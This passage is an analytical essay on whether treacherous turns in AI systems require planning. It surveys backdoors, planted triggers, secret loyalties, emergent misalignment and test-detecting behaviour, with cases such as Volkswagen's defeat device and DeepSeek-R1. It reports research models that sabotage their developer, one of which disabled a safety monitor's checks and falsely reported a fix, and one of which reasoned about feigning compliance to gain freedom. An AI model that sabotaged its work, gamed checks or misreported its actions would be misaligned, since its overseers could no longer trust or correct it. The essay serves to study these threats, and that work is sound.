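The lack of an adversary also affects the timing of an attack. A saboteur who installs a backdoor can choose a trigger that will occur at a useful moment, as the researchers did with the bow of light, and a schemer can decide for itself when to attack. If a fixed rule arises by accident, nobody has chosen the moment, so the comparison with backdoors gives no reason to expect a well-timed attack. The comparison answers the planning view only in cases where someone has planned the attack for the model.

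Investigators could also compare the suspect model with the original model in the right-hand column, which may still exist. But the developers may never have had a copy of the robustly aligned model in the left-hand column, which is the one they were trying to make.

### A rare fault or a betrayal

The objection that all this describes only an ordinary fault has some force, because the sampling arithmetic is the same for a treacherous turn and a random failure. Suppose a model has no trigger and misbehaves at random, once in every 100 million inputs. A million tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and a billion uses a day would produce about ten failures. In a footnote, ARC makes a similar point about AI systems in general. A system usually spends longer in use than in training, so a small constant probability of catastrophe could escape notice in training but make a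 catastrophe likely eventually.

They can differ in whether their failures come at the times when failure does the most harm. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic, from high-stakes settings, where one could be. Good average performance is enough in low-stakes settings, but in high-stakes settings developers need to avoid the worst failures.

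Suppose the model does a billion tasks a day, and 1,000 of them give it wide access to important systems. If ten random faults a day are spread evenly over all tasks, a task with wide access will have a fault about once every 270 years. Suppose instead that the model misbehaves only when it has wide access and some further condition holds, and that this also happens ten times a day. The average failure rate is one in 100 million in both cases, so an engineer who looked only at that rate would miss that every failure in the second case occurs where it could be catastrophic.

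High stakes also make the trigger more likely to be missing from tests. Developers test a model in a sandbox or with limited access, because a failure while it controlled important systems would do too much damage. Their tests therefore leave out the situations in which failure matters most. The warehouse owners kept the vault locked during their ten thousand tests for the same reason. If the robot had instead frozen whenever a moth landed on its camera, it would have had an ordinary fault. Moths would have landed there at all sorts of times, usually while the vault was locked, so the owners could have discovered the problem without losing any gold.

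A fixed rule with no intention behind it can therefore be more than an ordinary fault, provided its trigger tends to occur when the stakes are high. ARC would probably still disagree with part of this conclusion. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by accident, and that deceptive systems take them more often because they sometimes decide to. This objection to premise 2 is persuasive for a model that misbehaves at random, but less so for one whose rule switches on a complicated skill it already has.

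A fixed trigger still leaves unexplained why the model would turn when the stakes are high. A planner would calculate when an attack would be worthwhile, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that coincides with high stakes. Without either, the link would have to come from training, perhaps because developers had corrected the model's behaviour in every situation they could safely set up and had never seen how it behaved in the others.

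## The view that danger depends on breadth, not intention

A third view is that a system's danger depends on breadth, meaning how many situations set off its harmful behaviour and how many harmful things it can then do, whether or not it intends any of them. Planning may be the wrong test of danger, because a fixed rule that happens to take effect at a bad moment can do as much damage as a plan. This view draws on recent research into AI models that secretly serve someone.

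### Two scales for secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, whom they call the *principal*, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. In their summary of the paper, they add that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

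This extra condition matters in at least one real case. In July 2025, people discovered that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from what the model knew about its own origins. Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under the stricter definition, but it arguably did under the looser one. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

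Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations that trigger the harmful behaviour, from a single password or signal in the environment to any interaction in which the model, which assesses them all, sees a chance to help its principal. *Action breadth* is the range of things the model may do once triggered, from one act fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular flaw into a program, to whatever the model judges would help its principal most.

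Suppose the guard robot secretly serves a rival warehouse. The two scales give four versions of it:

| When it acts | One set act | Whatever helps the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the vault door is unlocked | Takes the gold and leaves by the main gate | Works out what would hurt the owners most, which might be theft or a fire |
| On every patrol | Drops one coin over the fence for the rival to collect | Looks for any opening, such as a careless guard or an unread contract |

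An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both scales. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, gives the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, and then fails to engage its target. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), Kwon calls such behaviour "an executed reflex", because the attacker chose both the trigger and the response. The trigger can be fairly abstract, such as any conversation about a certain topic, which makes activation somewhat broader, but the attacker still specifies the response.

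A loyalty can also have a narrow trigger but a broad range of actions. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a model that starts to pursue a hidden goal when it sees a password. It behaves like any other model until then, but afterwards it chooses its own methods for pursuing the goal.

Political bias is the reverse case, with broad activation and narrow action. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that attackers have trained to favour the Chinese Communist Party. Such a model might act on its bias in every conversation about politics, but only by slanting its answers.

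A loyalty that needs no password is broad on both scales. Forethought's example is a model that uses its full strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal all the time. This version is closest to Bostrom's schemer, except that the schemer pursues its own goals.

Most of the research covers the narrow versions. Kwon and colleagues say early work has shown that people can build these, but that it is still unknown whether current methods could produce a model that judges for itself when to act or what to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a forum post, calls loyalties at the broad end of either scale the most worrying.

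### Why one might count situations and acts

Breadth appeals to people who want to measure danger without first deciding what a model thinks. They can put a model in thousands of situations and record how many lead to harm and how many kinds of harm occur. They don't have to decide whether a model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice has a view about what Alice believes. Breadth also makes mixed designs easier to classify. A robot that checks the door by a fixed rule and then plans the theft clearly has narrow activation and broad action, even though it is hard to classify as either a planner or a reflex.

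Breadth also plausibly explains why flexible deception seems worse than a reflex. The child who has learned only to say "I've brushed my teeth" can mislead her father about one thing at one time of day, while the older child who wets the toothbrush to make the lie convincing can mislead many people about many things. If the younger child memorised a suitable lie for each of ten thousand situations, she would still lack the concept of deception, but her father would have almost as much reason to check what she told him as if she were the older child. On the breadth view, he should worry about how many lies she has available, and her understanding matters only because it usually gives her more of them.

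However, breadth is hard to measure because the result depends on which situations investigators include. When Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts differently, their estimates of how often the same models gave bad responses changed substantially. If investigators leave out every situation that contains a backdoor's trigger, they will measure the backdoor's breadth as zero.

The broad ends of the scales also rely on claims about how the model decides, which the breadth view was supposed to do without. Kwon and colleagues describe a model there that "assesses" its situation and uses its own judgment. Bostrom's schemer may assess every situation for years and strike only once. Its activation is very broad if we count the situations it assesses, but as narrow as a backdoor's if we count only those in which it does harm. An investigator who avoids claims about the model's mind has to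 use the second count, and would rate the schemer as fairly harmless until it struck.

### Frequency and harm

Even a perfect measure of breadth would not be a measure of danger. Eshra and colleagues say that safety measures should relate the severity of a behaviour to the probability that it occurs. A simple way to do this is to calculate the expected harm each time someone uses the model:

expected harm per use = the sum over all situations s of f(s) × a(s) × h(s)

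Here f(s) is how often situation s comes up, a(s) is the chance that the harmful behaviour activates in it, and h(s) is the average harm if it does. Activation breadth is roughly the number of situations where a(s) is above zero. It doesn't measure how common those situations are or how much harm results. Action breadth can raise h(s), since a model with more options may find a more damaging one, but a single fixed action can also be disastrous.

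In 10 per cent of uses, a hypothetical shopping assistant recommends a product that costs the customer $1 more than it should. Its expected harm is 0.1 × $1, or 10 cents per use. A second hypothetical assistant never overcharges anyone, but in one use per 100 million it destroys records at a bank and causes $1 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $1 billion ÷ 100 million, or $10 per use. The second assistant is 100 times as harmful on average, although its fault occurs ten million times less often and could depend on a single trigger.

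If losing the records cost less than $10 million, however, the overcharging would do more harm in total. So neither breadth nor severity alone is enough to rank these two systems.

The same applies to action breadth. Suppose two models each misbehave in one use per 1,000. The first plays one of 500 different practical jokes, which cost the victim $2 on average, while the second always deletes the customer's database, which costs $50,000. The first model has 500 times the action breadth, but its expected harm is $0.002 per use, compared with $50 for the second.

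Breadth does increase expected harm when one model does everything harmful that another does, at least as often and with results at least as bad, and also does harm in other situations. So breadth is a good guide for comparing a backdoor with a broader version of the same backdoor, but a poor one for comparing a backdoor in a bank's software with a bias in a chatbot.

### Discovery

The calculation so far assumes that nobody fixes the faults, but developers who find one can correct it or withdraw the model, and they will usually find a broad fault sooner. A thousand tests of the shopping assistants would reveal about 100 cases of overcharging, but would have only about one chance in 100,000 of revealing the attack on the bank. If the developers fix only what they find, they will release the second assistant with its fault intact.

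Discovery after release can matter even more. Suppose that each time a fault causes harm h, there is a chance d that someone notices, and that the developers then withdraw the model at once. On average the fault will occur 1/d times before withdrawal, so:

expected total harm = h ÷ d

If one overcharged customer in 1,000 notices, the overcharging costs about $1,000 in total. Everyone notices when a bank loses its records, so the developers withdraw that model after the first attack, but by then it has cost $1 billion. The frequency of the fault doesn't change these totals, because a more frequent fault only reaches them sooner. Frequency does matter if withdrawal takes time. With a billion uses a day, each day of delay would cost $100 million for the overcharging and $10 billion for the attacks.

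Banerjee and Aarne rank political bias as the least concerning kind of tampering for this reason. It activates much more broadly than an ordinary backdoor, but evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics, while a backdoor can stay dormant during their tests. They still rank loyalties that are broad on both scales as the most severe long-term threat, because a scheming model may be able to conceal how broad its loyalty is.

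An attacker therefore has a reason to keep a loyalty narrow. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who tries to make a model favour North Korea in conversations about the Korean peninsula. If training instead makes the model support authoritarian governments everywhere, users will soon notice and the attacker will have gained nothing. Kwon and colleagues report that Lamerton and Roger trained models with narrow secret loyalties in 2026, and that auditors with realistic access to the models' behaviour could not distinguish these models from ordinary ones.

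Broad behaviour is easier to encounter than narrow behaviour, but not always easier to recognise. In a scenario set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds security flaws to software across much of the American economy. Each flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, and the flaws are no more frequent than one would expect in AI-written code. Nobody discovers the cause for nine months. Kwon notes that investigators can test a suspected backdoor trigger by running it, but to prove that a model favours some principal, they need many tests in varied situations and have to separate favouritism from noise.

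Recognising a bias doesn't remove it either. Banerjee and Aarne say that developers can reliably detect systematic political bias but have trouble tracing it to particular training examples. Further training can suppress the obvious cases while subtle patterns persist. The formula h ÷ d treats harm as ending at discovery, so it underestimates the harm from faults like these.

### An audit of open saboteurs

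Anthropic has tested how well its own audit catches sabotage that a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) took a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work and trained three models from it to sabotage the company by, for example, deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The models did this mainly when working on Anthropic's own projects. When one was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, it emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

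The researchers mixed the saboteurs with two benign models and ran a blind test. An automated auditing agent called Petri ran Anthropic's usual audit on them, which produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

He identified all five models correctly. He thought it more than 97 per cent likely that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic, and gave the benign models less than a 50 per cent chance of being saboteurs.

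On its own, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one the researchers had trained on the most blatant sabotage. It almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts. But when it combined thousands of transcripts into average scores and an overall report, that evidence got lost among many examples of erratic behaviour, which the benign models also showed. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

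This failure is like ranking the shopping assistants by how often they go wrong. An average can hide a few serious faults among many small ones, so an auditor assessing how dangerous a model is should look at its worst behaviour as well as its typical behaviour.

The audit is good evidence that testers can catch sabotage when it is fairly broad and open. The auditing agent found examples even from models that had committed blatant sabotage in less than 1 per cent of their responses on a separate set of coding tasks. But the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say it would have been trivial to find all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as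 well as the released models.

They expect much more difficulty with a model that does only slightly poor work, since each failure could be an honest mistake. Auditors might then have to compare average performance across many tasks, which their automated agents have not yet done effectively. A model that recognises an audit might also behave well until it is over. The result therefore provides little evidence about a rule with one rare trigger or a schemer that waits.

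### Goals as a source of breadth

Someone who thinks intention matters can accept this arithmetic and reply that breadth needs an explanation. Kwon's comparison of backdoors and secret loyalties provides one. An attacker who installs an ordinary backdoor has to specify what the model will do and when, whereas one who installs a loyalty specifies a general goal, such as "advance X's interests", and the model works out what to do in each situation. To do this, it must know who X is and what X wants, notice opportunities, judge the risk of getting caught and choose a suitable action. Once it can do these things, it can act in situations the attacker never thought of.

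Suppose the warehouse owners replace the vault with a safe in another building. The lookup robot's rule applies only to the vault door, so it will never steal anything again. A robot whose goal is to help the rival can still look for a way into the safe. If the owners had measured both robots' breadth before the move, they could have got the same result for each and badly misjudged how dangerous one of them would be.

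Breadth can also grow as models improve. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the same kind of tampering might produce a simple bias in a current model and sophisticated scheming in a more capable one. Someone who only counted the current model's harmful acts would not predict this change, but someone who knew that the tampering had instilled a goal might.

A goal can also restrict what a model does. A loyal model may decline a chance to help its principal because the risk of exposure is too high, so it will do harm in fewer situations than it could. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a forum post, argues that loyalty also rules out some of the most extreme actions. An AI that wants only to make paperclips might have a reason to kill everyone, but an AI devoted to a company's chief executive needs him alive, because his interests can change and the AI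 has to keep track of them. It would also have to avoid things he would condemn, presumably including harm to his family. The range of possible actions is still very wide, but knowing the goal gives us some idea of which ones to expect.

In one transcript from Anthropic's audit, an employee ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, the possibility that the order was a test, and the idea that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. A count of harmful acts would miss this case, because only the reasoning revealed the goal. Treutlein and colleagues caution that their training method may have made the models unusually likely to state such goals, so auditors can't rely on finding them written down.

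These examples show that goals can produce breadth, but not that goals are necessary for it. In some experiments, narrow training has led models to misbehave in unrelated situations that nobody specified. Forethought's note on data poisoning describes another possibility, in which a password removes a model's safeguards and makes it obey whatever instructions follow. Only the password activates this behavior, but the range of actions it allows is extremely broad. The model needs no hidden goal and doesn't have to judge when to act, because the person who knows the password supplies the goal and chooses the moment. Forethought considers such a model a lot less worrying than one with a secret loyalty, though perhaps much harder to defend against.

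## Where a fixed policy comes from if the system does not plan

In Forethought's example, the person who knows the password decides when the harm begins. Many fixed rules have nobody to choose the moment, and most conditions that could trigger a rule are unrelated to whether there is an opportunity to do harm. If the warehouse staff leave the vault unlocked for one hour in every thousand, a trigger unrelated to the vault, such as a moth landing on the robot's camera, will fall in an unlocked hour about one time in a thousand. A robot that obeys through all the locked hours and steals in the first unlocked one therefore looks designed, and something must have matched its rule to the opportunity.

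The first point on which views of the treacherous turn conflict is whether only a planner could match its betrayal to a time when it matters. If so, a system that doesn't plan would rarely betray anyone at such a time. But the match could also come from a test that removes some behaviours and keeps others, from the system's designers, from an attacker, or by accident.

### Digital organisms that played dead

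The simulated organisms that forum users declined to call treacherous were selected by a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, gives the full story. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, worked with programs that copied themselves and sometimes mutated. A program that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster.

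Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Faster replication would have confused his results, so he tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

Replication rates stayed constant at first and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise. He discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating, so they appeared dead and passed the test. In the normal environment they replicated faster than their parents.

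This is a fixed conditional policy whose trigger is the absence of the test inputs. No program had to predict anything. Mutations changed the programs at random, and the test deleted those that replicated quickly while being tested. Programs that were slow everywhere lost the competition to replicate. Together, the test and the competition favoured only programs that were fast in the normal environment and slow in the test. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution has no foresight or intentions, so this is a clear counterexample to the claim that a rule well matched to its circumstances must come from a planner.

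Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some tasks sped up replication, and the organisms now performed them only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards.

The gamble could succeed because the test took place only when a mutation occurred, while the benefit lasted for generations. Suppose 100 mutants each have an even chance of deletion, and the 50 or so survivors gain 10 per cent on the rest of the population in each generation. They make up their losses in about eight generations and then pull ahead.

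This second strategy has no trigger. The organism behaves the same way inside and outside the test and passes by luck, so randomising the inputs had removed the cue but not the pressure to pass the test. Repeated tests would have made luck less effective without ruling it out. An organism that did the task half the time would have about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten tests, while one that did it one time in 20 would pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

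Lehman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks did very well even though they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Randomising the order, a change similar to the one made for the organisms, solved the problem. In both cases, behaviour that seemed to require some understanding came from a pattern the researchers had left in the test by mistake.

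However, selection explains more easily why a system would behave well in tests than why it would attack once people could no longer stop it. Ofria's organisms faced the test repeatedly, and each failure removed a program that had shown its speed. An irreversible takeover happens at most once, so no process can select for systems that have already succeeded at it.

The organisms also benefited from fast replication outside the test. Many AI models stop learning when training ends, so nothing that happens after release can reinforce harmful behaviour. A similar split could still arise within training if one process rewards a behaviour while another punishes only its visible signs. Something like this happened with the loan model that Smith and colleagues discuss, which learned to disfavour certain nationalities in a way its monitor did not detect.

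### Volkswagen's emissions software

People can also match the behavior to the conditions themselves. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test and made them less effective in all normal driving.

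Official tests take place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, and follow a published sequence of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of what the software sensed: the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. These inputs closely tracked the test procedure. Some of the larger cars also had a timer. According to DieselNet, a technical website about diesel engines, their software kept emissions low for the 1,370 seconds that the first phases of the test take, then began to leave the low-emission mode one second later.

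Emissions differed greatly between the modes. The main excess pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. In normal driving, cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted level, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. Yacobucci (2015), in a note for the US Congress, reports the EPA's initial range as 10 to 40 times. The EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* gives the limit for the Volkswagen Jetta diesel as 0.07 grams per mile, so 40 times the limit would be 2.8 grams. That is more than double the 1.25 grams that an earlier standard allowed diesel cars in the mid-1990s, although the EPA warns that differences between the programmes make such comparisons difficult.

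The planning behind this happened years before anyone drove the cars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for stricter American standards. They realised they couldn't both meet the NOx limit and attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat. The department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* reports that one of them, Liang, admitted that he and others designed the software to pass the tests.

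The engineers predicted and compared results, as a planner does, but they were choosing a rule for the car rather than a single action. Write π for a possible rule, F(π) for what the designers expect to happen if the car follows it, and W for the score they give to that result. Then:

π_installed = the rule π for which W(F(π)) is highest

The car needs neither F nor W. So planning can happen in the process that made a policy, and an investigator who finds no planning inside a system can't conclude that nobody planned what it does.

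This weakens but doesn't refute the view that betrayal needs planning. Someone who holds that view could argue instead for the weaker claim that a well-timed betrayal needs planning by either the system or the people behind it. The Volkswagen case fits that claim, but Ofria's organisms don't, because he had designed his test to prevent the result he got.

Where the planning happens also affects what the system can do when circumstances change. Some of the Volkswagens developed hardware failures around 2012, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was overstressing the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that each car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software use the steering angle to detect tests more reliably. A car that planned might have worked out some of this for itself, but these cars followed the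 old rule until people updated it.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in March 2014 when they published on-road emissions measurements for some of the cars. The cars were being tested, but the driving did not match the official procedure, so the rule left the controls weakened. The case of the guard robot and the engineer with the off switch is similar. A planner with the goal of passing would have kept emissions low whenever it detected that someone was measuring its exhaust. The software could not hide the discrepancy once it was public, so Volkswagen employees tried to. The U.S. Department of Justice says they spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations.

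### Planted triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor supplies the rule, as Volkswagen's engineers did, but has to hide it from the developers as well as outside testers. Choosing a cue that tends to accompany an opportunity takes some foresight. An attacker who controls the cue, like the person with Forethought's password, can instead wait for an opportunity and then give the cue. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that planted triggers can survive later safety training.

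Work by Ashcraft and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory lets us compare planted triggers with ordinary training in the same games. Their second game, the Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut across a forbidden square.

| Game and agent | Without planting | With planting |
|---|---|---|
| Link in a fixed layout, with a table of expected rewards | Betrayal, memorised as one sequence of moves | Not tried |
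| Link in varied layouts, with a neural network | No betrayal | Honest work, then an attack, in 75 to 89 rounds out of 100 |
| Absent Supervisor, with a neural network | No betrayal | Forbidden square only when the supervisor was absent, every time |

The result of 75 to 89 rounds comes from a test in which the better bow arrived during the round, so Link had to leave the shopkeeper alone before it came and attack afterwards. This was harder than the tests in which Link had the bow from the start or never had it. Two of the three agents had learned the two behaviours in separate rounds, but they still usually switched at the right point. A hand-written program used for comparison switched correctly in all 100 rounds.

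Ashcraft and colleagues say that the behaviour they planted is indistinguishable from what a true treacherous turn would produce, which supports the view that a fixed rule is enough to cause the harm. But because they built in the link between the cue and the attack, their agents aren't evidence that such links arise by themselves.

Planting the policy differs little from ordinary training in these games. The shortcut already earns the agent more when the supervisor is away, so the rewards favour the conditional policy even without intervention. The unplanted agents lacked a way to discover that policy and keep following it. More varied experience might be enough for some future agent. Outside these games, though, developers would presumably not let a model practise harmful acts in high-stakes situations until it had learned that they were rewarded.

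### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Finding conditional misbehaviour in a released model does not show whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, may be an accidental case. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests in which the American security company asked the model to write computer programs. With no political or other context in the instructions, 19 per cent of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike told the model that it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent. This detail, like the others CrowdStrike added, was irrelevant to the coding task.

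CrowdStrike describes the relative increase as almost 50 per cent, though it works out to 43 per cent. The share of vulnerable programs rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 82 more in every 1,000. Someone who found a flaw in one program written for Tibet couldn't tell whether the word "Tibet" had caused it, since about 190 of the 272 flawed programs per 1,000 would be expected without it.

CrowdStrike paired 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of context and political references, and sent each resulting prompt five times. That produced 30,250 answers from each model tested, but only 250 for each combination, so the Tibet figure corresponds to 68 programs out of 250. If the true rate were 19 per cent and the answers were independent, a result this high would occur in about one in 1,000 combinations. Across 120 combinations, the chance of at least one such result would be roughly one in ten,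 so the highest figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The wider pattern is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive subjects, including the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger biases.

Another language model scored the code. CrowdStrike compared its scores with a person's on 85 answers and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Errors spread evenly across the prompts would tend to hide a difference between them. But if political words in a program also made the judging model more likely to label the code vulnerable, they could produce some of the apparent effect.

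CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training to meet them might have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities. Those associations could then have affected its code, since narrow training has had unexpected effects in other models. If so, the worse code was an unintended side effect of deliberately training the model how to talk about politics.

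Sabotage would also explain why the extra flaws affect groups that the Chinese government opposes. The small size of the effect doesn't rule out sabotage, because a saboteur might want flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. But training on political material could have produced the same pattern as a side effect, without anyone intending these groups to receive worse code.

The model's refusals are a clearer example of a fixed rule. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without any outside filter, so it concludes that this response must be in the model's weights. The refusals fit the content rules well enough that DeepSeek may have trained them in deliberately. If so, the company did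 the planning, as Volkswagen did.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Soon after Grok 4's release, The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the model searched for Musk's views. Outsiders could examine both the instructions and the written reasoning behind these searches. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched Musk's posts on the social network X, wrote that his stance could provide context given his influence, and answered "Israel". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer referred to Musk's views.

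Willison got the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a chatbot, and found no instruction from xAI to do this. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to search for sources that represented all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own.

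The model's response to a small change in wording supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of each side's arguments. The behaviour was also inconsistent. In another user's test with the original wording, the model searched for Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine".

xAI's own explanation was much the same, and the company added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) also quotes xAI as promising a fix to the underlying model. The company had an interest in calling the behaviour unintended, and a system prompt can't show what happened in training. Still, an accident fits the evidence better than a secret instruction does, particularly since the model showed its searches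 to anyone who looked.

Grok 4, however, is a doubtful example of a rule without planning. Its written reasoning included working out what would help answer the question before choosing a search, which is at least some of the deliberation that a fixed conditional policy lacks. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a better example in this respect, but the subject of the prompt only changed the odds of a flaw, and most of the code R1 wrote when the prompt mentioned Tibet had no severe vulnerabilities.

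### Testing whether ordinary training links harm to high stakes

R1's flaws varied with the subject of the prompt, and Grok's searches varied with the prompt's wording. An accidental treacherous turn would require a model to behave worse because more is at stake, and neither case shows this. To show it, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping other features of the task the same.

Researchers could start with a model whose full training record is available, to check whether anyone had paired a cue with harmful behaviour. They would then write pairs of tasks matched for subject, length and difficulty. In one task of each pair, the model could change a practice database. In the other, it would appear to control the only copy of a hospital's records, although the hospital would be simulated. If the model did serious damage in three out of 10,000 tasks of the first kind and 60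 out of 10,000 of the second, the stakes would be a plausible trigger. Finding the same result over several training runs and many kinds of task would make it less likely that the model was responding to something incidental, such as the word "hospital".

This would not rule out planning. To test for it, the researchers could include high-stakes tasks in which damage would gain the model nothing, like the unlocked but empty vault. If the model stopped doing damage in those tasks, it would be more likely that it was comparing results.

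The researchers would also need to find out whether training had created the link. One possible cause is that developers correct bad behaviour only in situations they can safely set up. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model that sometimes damages files, correcting one only on low-stakes tasks and the other on both low-stakes and simulated high-stakes tasks. They would then test both copies on new high-stakes tasks. If only the first copy still did damage, the gap in its corrections would be a good explanation, and one that doesn't require anyone to have chosen the trigger. If both copies behaved well, that would suggest good behaviour learned at low stakes had carried over, at least for this model and this kind of harm.

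## How far trigger-keyed behaviour spreads

The lookup robot's rule allows only one crime, but in a language model, a cue that training ties to one kind of misbehaviour might also change the model's answers about medicine, money and politics. The second disagreement about the treacherous turn is whether a trigger leads to one act or can change a model's behaviour as a whole.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

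In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure programs without being asked to and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

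*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One contained secure code written for the same requests, and the other contained the same insecure code, but requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the spread. Betley and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the malicious intent that would explain why an assistant inserted flaws into code without being asked.

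Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions too, but only with the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues report that, even without a planted trigger, wording the questions to resemble coding tasks raised the share of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, ran a similar trigger experiment on three smaller models. The training data contained only harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport, always with a trigger. It included no examples of good behaviour without the trigger, so it did not teach the models to behave well when the trigger was absent. Saxena then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader, and had another language model grade the answers.

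After medical training they did so anyway. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much more leakage in a single model trained on risky financial advice with four different triggers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers without the trigger | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (Saxena, three models) | 0–1% | 12–23% |
| Sports advice (Saxena, three models) | 1–3% | 9–26% |
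| Financial advice (Saxena, three models) | 6–16% | 21–40% |
| Financial advice (Zhao and colleagues, four triggers) | 28–49% | 57–67% |

In every row, the trigger makes misconduct more common on subjects outside the training data. This is good evidence that a trigger's effect isn't limited to the behaviour the model practised. The rates without the trigger are less consistent, and in both studies the models trained on finance also misbehave without it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge, which makes bad financial advice harder to separate from everything else.

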